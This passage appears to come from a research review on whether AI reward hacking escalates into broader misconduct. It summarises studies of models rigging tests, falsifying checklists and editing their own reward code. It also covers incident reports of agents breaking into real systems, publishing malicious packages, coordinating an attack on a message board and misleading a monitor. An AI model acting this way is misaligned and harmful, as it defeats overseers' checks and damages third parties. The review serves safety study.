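3. Report that a checklist is complete when it is not, although a note in the file says the user will check.
4. Make the same false report when the file has no such note.
5. Edit the code that computes the model's own reward (tested but never trained).

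In the fifth task, the user asks how many training episodes the model has completed, but no file contains the answer. The model can find its reward function and a simple test meant to detect changes to it.

The researchers used expert iteration, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The model attempted a task many times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that earned enough reward before giving it the next task. They ended the run if a task yielded fewer than ten successful attempts. The tasks came from a study by Carson Denison and colleagues, which the researchers describe as showing that models trained on such a sequence of tasks can generalize from flattery to tampering with their own reward.

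With this standard method, gpt-4o-mini did not edit its reward function in any of three runs. Two ended after the second task because the model produced too few false checklists to train on. Only the third completed all four training tasks, so the negative result depends heavily on that run. The test was also small for such a rare event. If the model edited its reward function once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 1,024 attempts would include no edits about 36 percent of the time.

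McKee-Reid and colleagues then changed how the model generated its training examples. After a failed attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote down how it could do better and tried again, up to a total of five attempts. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens (short pieces of text). In two of the three runs with reflection, the trained model later edited its reward function, though very rarely, even though it could not reflect during the test. In one case it wrote that the change would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score." Other transcripts were less clearly deceptive. In some, the model tried to finish the missing checklist items, although the instructions said it was too late.

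The figures also provide some evidence for the stepping-stone argument. Before any training, gpt-4o-mini made no false checklist reports in 10,240 attempts, so its true rate was probably below 0.03 percent. In the standard run that went furthest, after training on the first two tasks, the model made 19 false reports on the third within a budget of 1.5 million tokens. At a rate of 0.03 percent, 19 false reports would take about 63,000 attempts, leaving fewer than 24 tokens for each, which is too few to find the checklist and write a reply. The earlier training must therefore have raised the rate.

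It is less clear that learning to flatter caused the increase. The poetry task also taught the model to search through folders and write an answer to a file, skills it needed again for the checklist. A control model trained to score the poems honestly would show how much of the increase came from practice with the tools.

A model that can reflect between attempts may discover a fairly serious hack without first earning reward for a mild one. With reflection but no training, gpt-4o-mini falsified the fourth task's checklist in 2 percent of its series of attempts, and the most successful stronger model did so in up to 97 percent. But reflection alone never led gpt-4o-mini or the larger gpt-4o to edit the reward function.

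McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that they used one model, a small budget and default training settings, and that results varied a lot between runs. Their tasks also rewarded only gaming, whereas ordinary training usually rewards honest work too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly cautions that the training conditions in the original curriculum study may not arise naturally.

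### How soon a hack takes over

Deng and colleagues used GRPO to train two small models on programming problems where the models could earn reward either by solving the problem honestly or by hacking. They did 325 runs with 33 training recipes. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version that always passed. In the other 20 runs, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to examples in the prompt.

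Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Some took much longer, while others that rarely hacked at first found the exploit and quickly used it more. Onset also depended on the training recipe and on chance. The median onset of five runs differed by an average of 23.5 percent from that of five more runs of the same recipe.

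Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other responses for each problem. In simplified form, the update is

new shares ∝ α × old shares + β

The first term amplifies or suppresses tendencies that a model already has on a problem. The second adds a tendency that can come from rewards on other problems. In the full version, the simulator applies this rule to the change in log-odds since training began. That change starts at zero, so the first term has no effect until the second term produces a change.

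Suppose the added term raises the log-odds of hacking by 0.1 at every step. If the probability of hacking starts at 1 percent, it reaches about 7 percent after 20 steps. If each step also amplifies the accumulated change by 10 percent, it reaches about 76 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a habit that spreads weakly between problems can quickly become dominant once it reinforces itself.

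After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one with an average error of 11.3 percent. That average slightly overstates SimHack's accuracy, because one recipe contributed an error of exactly zero. When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last training step instead, so hacking may never have dominated the runs with that recipe. Without that recipe, the average error is about 12.9 percent, still well below the error from using five real runs.

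Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues explain that a rare hack is more likely to appear and earn reward when there are more rollouts. For instance, a hack with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one rollout appears in about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 and 6.2 percent of groups of 64.

Hacking also started earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many other orderings, possibly because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hack. Wu and Tang's experiments also suggested that hacking grows when honest success is scarce. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to help design four other orderings, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary ones.

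The easy-first ordering ranks problems by how often the untrained model solves them, not by how serious the wrongdoing is. The simulator also puts every hack in the same category. The experiments therefore measure how common hacking becomes, but not whether the hacks become more serious.

### A small number of bad examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied where the first hacks come from. Their models had to reach a target number by combining a set of numbers with arithmetic. A model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file that checked the answer, so it could pass by changing the target to a number it could reach or by making the check always succeed.

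When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. They then tried a common preparatory step, fine-tuning models on solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept about 15,600 solutions that passed the check, but about 190 of these (1.2 percent) were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

At first, the fine-tuned models still almost never hacked. Several began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, including models that had stayed honest without the fine-tuning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked more than 96 percent of the time in the final tests. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same examples but hardly ever hacked.

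To check that the hacks in the data were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. The models trained on 5 percent hacks were the slowest to start hacking, and two of the three also ended up hacking less. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, hacked about 19 percent of the time, compared with roughly half at the higher proportions.

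This is good evidence for part of the stepping-stone argument. A change too small to notice before reinforcement learning can determine whether a hack takes hold during it. But the examples and the later behavior were the same kind of hack, so the experiment doesn't show a mild hack leading to a severe one. One model trained on o4-mini's examples disabled the check in nearly all its hacks, while a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target.

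The habit did carry over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the models could see only some of the tests. An AI monitor judged which solutions were hacks, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

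These percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they can rise even if a model doesn't hack more often. Suppose a model passes on 50 problems, two of them by hacking, for a rate of 4 percent. If it then forgets how to solve 45 of the others, two of its five passes are hacks, and the rate is 40 percent. Khalifa and colleagues had a good reason to choose this measure, since otherwise a model that failed everything would look honest. But they also found that some models lost the ability to solve Countdown problems as they learned to hack, so the number of hacks on HumanEval would be worth reporting too.

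On HumanEval, the models mostly copied expected answers from the visible tests into their programs. That is arguably less serious than disabling a check. The hacking spread to a new kind of task without escalating.

### Hacks that pass between agents

A model can also pick up a hack outside training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied coding agents, which are language models that write programs and save them as files. They trained models on documents about testing software, including ways to defeat it, and then with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. They used two models that had learned to hack as the source agents. One usually used a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass, and the other mostly ended the testing program early with a success signal.

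Other agents then received the source agents' passing programs as references for new problems. The researchers did not train these agents, so any change came from what they read. The table shows the percentage of these agents' submissions that contained a confirmed hack after they saw programs from the first source.

| Agent | 3 reference programs | 5 reference programs | 10 reference programs |
|---|---|---|---|
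| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Most of the smaller open-weight models (ones anyone can download) copied almost nothing. Hu and colleagues note that this may reflect a lack of skill as well as a reluctance to cheat. GPT-5.5 had the skill, and its first attempts were nearly always honest. But in the conditions with three and ten references, it hacked in 14.5 to 24.9 percent of the cases where it failed and could revise its program after seeing the test results, so testing only first attempts would have missed this behavior.

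The researchers also built chains in which each agent learned only from the passing programs of the agent before it. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. But on problems that a model usually couldn't solve, some chains kept hacking long after the source agent was gone. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacking became more common, and comments defending it became more frequent and persuasive.

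Hu and colleagues explain these differences with a formula that holds while hacks are still rare:

R = kθ / u

Here *k* is the number of reference programs, θ is the chance that an agent copies the hack when one reference contains it, and *u* is the agent's rate of honest success. Hacks become more common from one agent to the next when R is above 1 and less common when it is below 1. With five references and a 4 percent chance of copying, R is 0.4 if agents succeed honestly half the time and 2 if they do so 10 percent of the time. The formula assumes that agents pick their references at random and never hack without an example.

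This resembles Ashforth and Anand's account of how corruption outlasts the people who started it, including the spread of justifications. It is still a weak analogy for escalation, because later agents mostly repeated a hack they had seen. New employees in real companies may also take a practice further than their predecessors did, which the chains did not test.

### From one kind of misbehavior to others

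Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a broader change, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and other harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

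The educational examples serve as a control because their code is just as flawed. If they have no effect, the model must be learning something about the assistant's intentions, beyond how to write bad code. The control may be less reliable in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which educational examples also raised misalignment above its starting level.

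*School of Reward Hacks* (Mia Taylor and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a slippery slope because its training examples were minor. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned models on a large set of low-stakes reward hacks. The models went on to hack in new settings, and in some cases also did unrelated harmful things. Small wrongs therefore led to larger ones, but the larger ones had earned no reward, which fits a broad shift of character better than step-by-step escalation. Most of the training examples were also deliberate hacks, which would be far less common in ordinary training data.

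Both of those experiments used fine-tuning on written examples. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. They then tested the model in other situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the company would expand the model's own trading program.

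Misalignment rose at about the time the model began to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and it was lower in models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes. This last comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers chose which models could hack.

In a variant of the experiment, misalignment stopped rising once nearly every rollout hacked, which is the kind of stall the toy model predicts. Further training on a hack that already works may therefore do little more harm. However, these runs lasted only 24 steps, and the researchers didn't introduce new tasks, which might have made misalignment rise again.

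### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether emergent misalignment can be switched on and off. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made some of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. In the second, about 40 safe examples were enough to undo most of this, and the model then seemed to resist further misalignment.

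That resistance depended on answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The difference in length thus explains much of the apparently quick and lasting recovery, but not the original misalignment, which they reproduced. They conclude that the phenomenon is real but brittle, and that earlier work may have overestimated its robustness.

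Other evidence supports that caution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempted replication in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became consistently misaligned across repeated runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and reports more deception in every one after fine-tuning, but also less coherent answers. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. Some apparent misalignment may therefore be lost ability, since a less capable model can give bad advice without any change in its character. Rao and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting harmful answers only if they were reasonably coherent.

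The effect also depends on what researchers measure. Rao and colleagues found that their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions but changed little on a standard test of whether a model helps with harmful requests. "Broad" misalignment can therefore leave important kinds of behavior largely unchanged.

### Is a general habit easier to learn?

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn a general disposition more easily than a narrow one. A model that gives bad advice only about money has to learn where to stop as well as how to give bad advice, so it has more to learn than a model that gives bad advice about everything.

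*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning could change the whole model, models that misbehaved more often on the subject they were trained on also misbehaved more often elsewhere. A simple curve fitted this relationship very well (R² = 0.97). How much misbehavior carried over also depended on which layers the researchers trained. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and they compared training the first three with training the last three.

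| Layers trained | Slope | Misbehavior on the training subject | Misbehavior on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.63 | 2.3% to 50% | 2.3% to 23% |
| Last three | 0.37 | 2.3% to 50% | 2.3% to 10% |

The slopes are measured on a probit scale, which converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. The percentages are an illustration and assume that both kinds of misbehavior start at 2.3 percent. A rise from 2.3 to 50 percent is two units on this scale, and the slope is the share of that rise that carries over from one kind to the other. Training the last layers could preserve what the model had learned about one subject without making it unsafe on others, so a model can learn a narrow habit under the right conditions.

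How far a habit spreads also depends on the setting in which the model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned to hack while playing a character, such as a "Competitor." The hacking stayed largely within that character, with a narrowness of 34.6 points. When the researchers first trained the model to respond under the Competitor prompt much as it normally would, the hacking it then learned had a narrowness of only 2.0. For a "Playful Mentor," the same step reduced narrowness from 18.5 to about zero. A habit is therefore more likely to spread if the model learns it while behaving as it usually does, which is presumably the case in most commercial training.

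Neither set of experiments directly compares how quickly a model learns a general habit and a narrow one. That would require training two copies to misbehave equally often on one subject, rewarding one copy for staying honest on all other subjects, and counting the training steps each needed. If the restricted copy took much longer, the general habit would be easier to learn.

Jose and Stastny offer evidence for a slightly different explanation, that learning a habit also brings out whatever the model already associates with it. They trained a model on about 19,000 invented documents in which reward hackers answered ethical questions by weighing consequences. After the model learned to hack, it reasoned this way more often, while a model that learned to hack without training on the documents did not. Ordinary training text may similarly link cheating with other bad behavior, in which case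 learning one bad habit could bring out many others at once, without intermediate steps.

### The missing abrupt condition

None of these experiments compares a gradual route to severe misconduct with an abrupt one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that hacking appears through "an escalating hierarchy of mechanisms," but ranking hacks by severity doesn't show that a model must learn the milder ones first.

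| Experiment | How the models changed | Closest comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning on successful attempts | The model before training | Whether the whole curriculum has an effect |
| Deng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Random and other orderings | Whether the order of problems matters |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone | Whether earlier examples of a hack matter |
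| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for the sources, none for the others | Sources without the full training | Whether agents copy a hack |
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Secure or educational code | Whether the apparent intention matters |
| Taylor and colleagues | Fine-tuning | None between mild and severe hacks | Whether minor hacks lead to other harm |
| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning | Problems without loopholes | Whether hacking causes other misbehavior |
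| Rao and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Safe advice first | Whether the order of good and bad data matters |

The curriculum of McKee-Reid and colleagues would be the easiest to adapt. One copy of a model would train on flattery and then on false checklists, while another would train only on false checklists, with the same total number of examples. Researchers would then count how often each copy edited its reward function.

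They would need a model that sometimes falsifies a checklist without training, because otherwise the abrupt copy would have nothing to learn from. The untrained gpt-4o-mini never falsified one, but OpenAI's o1-mini did in about 1.1 percent of attempts at the fourth task. At that rate, 5,000 attempts would yield roughly 55 examples, about as many as were used in some stages of the original curriculum.

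The test would also have to be much larger. If the gradual copy edited its reward three times in 1,000 attempts and the abrupt copy once, the researchers would expect about three edits and one edit in a test of 1,024 attempts each, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 20,000 attempts each, they would expect about 60 and 20. They would still need to repeat the training several times, because the original runs differed so much.

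### What prevents or reverses the effect

Removing bad examples before training worked best in Countdown-Code. When Khalifa and colleagues removed o4-mini's hacks before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked during reinforcement learning and eventually solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly. Subtracting reward for each hack also helped, and larger penalties reduced hacking on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests reduced hacking too, but the model also stopped solving the problems.

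These results may be hard to reproduce in other settings. In Countdown-Code, a program can detect every hack by checking whether the model changed a file it should have left alone. If a monitor misses some hacks, a penalty could backfire, as in the toy model.

Another approach, called inoculation prompting, uses the training prompt to tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way still learned to hack but were about as well aligned on other tests as models that had never learned to hack. This is almost the reverse of moral disengagement in people. Welsh and colleagues thought excuses helped a small wrong lead to a larger one, but here an excuse from the developer seems to keep one kind of misconduct from spreading to others.

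Inoculation does not always work. Jose and Stastny note that Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites other experiments in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model in advance that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents. A model's statements about hacking are therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack will affect it.

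Hu and colleagues tested code review for agents that copy from each other. Asking an agent to inspect its own program reduced hacking in every model they tried, though most models still hacked sometimes. A separate reviewing agent blocked most hacks but also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed its tests, much as people judged a risky decision more favorably after a lucky outcome.

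Correcting a model after it has learned to misbehave is less reliable. Rao and colleagues' model recovered with safe examples, but risky examples could misalign it again once the answers were of similar length. In the curriculum study that McKee-Reid and colleagues replicated, the rate of reward tampering was below 1 percent, but neither training the model to stop gaming simpler tasks nor training it to be harmless removed the behavior, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three methods used in commercial training reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in response to particular cues, including harmless prompts. A retrained model can therefore pass a general test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training.

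## Evidence from released models, production training and incidents

Released models go through much longer training than the models in these experiments, on many more kinds of task, but developers publish little about how behavior changes during that training. Outsiders mostly have to compare finished models or rely on what a company reports after something has gone wrong.

### Comparing finished models

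*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on technical tasks where shortcuts were available, such as searching a large log file or building a small statistical model. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6 percent of its attempts (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning.

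R1-Zero's exploits also look more serious. V3 mostly read files that happened to contain answers, while R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to build a statistical model. It found that the checking program never opened the model, so it made up the accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

Stepwise widening could produce this pattern, but V3's rate means about two exploits in roughly 275 scored attempts, too few to show which kinds it uses most. The benchmark also lists V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for each of four groups of tasks. Those rates are hard to reconcile with so few attempts, because a single exploit would put a group's rate above 1 percent.

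V3 and R1-Zero were trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them doesn't show one model before and after reinforcement learning. V3's fine-tuning may have taught it to follow instructions more faithfully, which would explain part of the gap, since R1-Zero didn't have that training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce a high rate of shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included it, used none on the standard tasks, though they did in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of attempts at harder versions.

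Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to a before-and-after comparison. They tested four pairs of open-weight models in which the second model was trained from the first, partly with reinforcement learning. In one of the eight test settings, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In every pair, the second model gamed its instructions more often than the first, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent.

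The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on others. A 301 percent increase is roughly fourfold, which could mean a rise from 1 to 4 percent or from 10 to 40. Since the models had trained heavily on mathematics and code, the habit may have spread only weakly beyond the kind of work where they learned it. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat, so part of the increase reflects ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether training rewarded exploits directly or taught a general style of reasoning that finds them.

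Both comparisons cover only the end result of training, so they can't show whether the misconduct widened step by step, jumped suddenly, or came from a broad shift in the model's character.

### Changes during production training

Anthropic has published some measurements from its training runs. In September 2026, it assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. An AI classifier flagged training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, gave reasons to disregard it and then violated it.

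| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The most common form, in 42 percent of flagged episodes, was deciding that the tests would not check something. Anthropic found nothing in training as severe as the incidents.

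These rates are evidence against stepwise widening in the five runs, because arguing around constraints should have become more common if it had generally earned more reward than respecting them. But the overall rate could hide a rise on a few tasks. For example, if 1 percent of tasks rewarded the habit and its rate on those tasks grew from 2.5 to 80 percent, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.8 percentage points. A fall from 2.5 to 1.7 percent on the remaining tasks would cancel that rise. The classifier also depends on what models write, so a model that broke the same rules without writing an excuse would appear to have improved.

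Anthropic separately tested finished models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10. Most of its older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and scores have generally improved since. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4. Mythos 5 was clearly worse, at about 4, but the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

Anthropic has a partial explanation for that. It had built impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. Accepting a worse result because it fell within the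 range of past experience resembles the reasoning of NASA's shuttle managers, though this was one decision and not a series.

In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training, which averaged about 5.2 on the same scale. Further training with a broader set of such tasks lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is better evidence of a cause than the trend across models, because both versions started from the same point.

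OpenAI's evidence points in a more worrying direction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader that rewards the model prefers one way of writing a piece of code, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different way. The second set reverses these preferences. The researchers then calculated:

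grader gap = share of answers in a style when the grader favors it − share when the grader opposes it

If a model uses the style in 80 percent of answers in the first case and 30 percent in the second, the gap is 50 points. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3. It stayed near zero in comparisons that did not involve the grader, so the later versions were not simply better at absorbing documents. The late version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the job without it.

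A growing tendency to do whatever the grader rewards could connect mild hacks to severe ones, much like the shared features in the toy model. But Højmark and colleagues studied a single run and did not measure whether hacks became more serious. Their result is also compatible with Anthropic's, because the two companies measured different things and Anthropic's production training includes tasks meant to teach good behavior, which the o3 run lacked.

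Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack its rewards, then put it in a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The variant carried out the simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight production models never did. The experiment doesn't show whether the variant needed to learn mild hacks first.

### One long task

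Cheating can also increase within a single task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploit rates rose sharply when models had to complete five linked steps instead of four. Two factors could have contributed to this rise without one shortcut leading to another. First, each chain counts as one attempt, so a longer chain gives a model more chances to cheat per attempt. A model with a 2 percent chance of cheating at each step has about a 10 percent chance of cheating at least once in five steps. Second, the fifth step was the first that the benchmark graded on hidden data, so a model could no longer check its own work.

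In a more detailed case, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of breaking into a fictional company's system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a session of 1,881. Within another 40 actions, it had decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected the fictional company to install. It then spent more than 1,300 actions getting the package published, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details that one of them had exposed to enter a real company's database. It was preparing another package when the session ran out of time. During the session, it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

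Mythos 5 settled on the harmful plan near the beginning, and most of its later actions were attempts to carry it out. Although the sequence looks like a slippery slope, it is closer to a case where the model's willingness to do harm stayed the same as it met new obstacles. Entering the other company's database is the best candidate for a real escalation, because the plan had targeted the fictional company.

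The model's account of its situation did change. Anthropic went back to many points in the session and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. About 88 percent of its answers acknowledged the possibility shortly after it chose its plan, about 15 percent did by action 250, and almost none did later. As with the excuses in the dots experiment, these denials may have followed the misconduct instead of causing it.

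Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 had evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same computer output one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, roughly as often as without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of runs. A mistaken belief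 that the target wasn't real therefore can't fully explain what the model did.

Another test comes closer to showing a slippery slope. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the assigned task at points near harmful actions. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55 percent when it took one turn in between, and 40 percent when it took three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect," but three turns of any text might weaken a reminder. Inserting three turns of harmless work instead would show whether the misconduct itself made the difference.

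When models continued from the same record, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step toward its plan in about 23 percent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. The earlier actions were the same for each, so a model's disposition matters. These tests lack an abrupt condition, in which a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would come across the exposed login details without having done anything wrong beforehand.

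In two of the other incidents, the models had no way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but the command did not work. It then broke into an outside system. An internal research model went looking for other targets after its own shut down. When Anthropic reran that session with a permitted way to quit, the model quit within four turns every time. A working exit might have prevented some of the harm.

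Mythos 5's excuses also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's AI monitoring systems flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A reviewer who accepts the stated reason for each act can miss serious misconduct, whether or not it is getting worse.

### Hundreds of agents on a message board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes escalation in a group. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

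On the evening of July 8, one agent posted a request for help with its impossible task. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes they were supposed to capture. They then began projects to fool a program they believed would check how they had obtained the codes. On July 10, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, and early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. The share of agents on the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

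One early form of cheating made later cheating more attractive. An agent that had seen its calculated code expected to fail the check even if it later found an honest solution, so it had little to lose by cheating further. Other agents used this argument to recruit such agents for risky experiments. An executive who has overstated profits can likewise feel there is little to lose by continuing. As METR understands it, though, the agents were mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up the check and the calculated codes would have earned full marks.

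About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. That was nearly every agent active at the time, so the other 500 did not all refuse. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

The transcripts give only limited support to the idea that agents treated one another's conduct as permission. METR reports that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. This differs from the normalization of deviance, because they still saw the attack as wrong. Some agents may also have taken requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which makes this more plausible.

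Participation also jumped just after an agent confirmed that the method worked, so many agents may have joined because they now had something useful to do. The same messages included news of the method, requests for help and evidence that others were taking part. Researchers could separate these influences by giving one group of fresh agents only the technical discovery, telling another only that hundreds of agents had joined, and sending a third only a direct request.

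The group as a whole escalated over about three days, but agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly, without having spent days on the board's milder forms of cheating. A new employee can similarly learn a corrupt routine in the first week.

The investigation provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, but METR's agreement excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. If cheating with help from a board earned reward, training could have strengthened the habit before July, but the evidence in the report is not enough to confirm or rule this out.

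### Records that the companies control

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies investigating their own models, and first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it wrote. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed the fourth incident.

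Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Accident investigators rarely have so many uneventful records to search. But Anthropic was looking for serious incidents. To test for a slippery slope, it would also have to find sessions with small violations and count how many went on to larger ones.

METR's investigation was more independent, but it had limits too. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately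 misleading.

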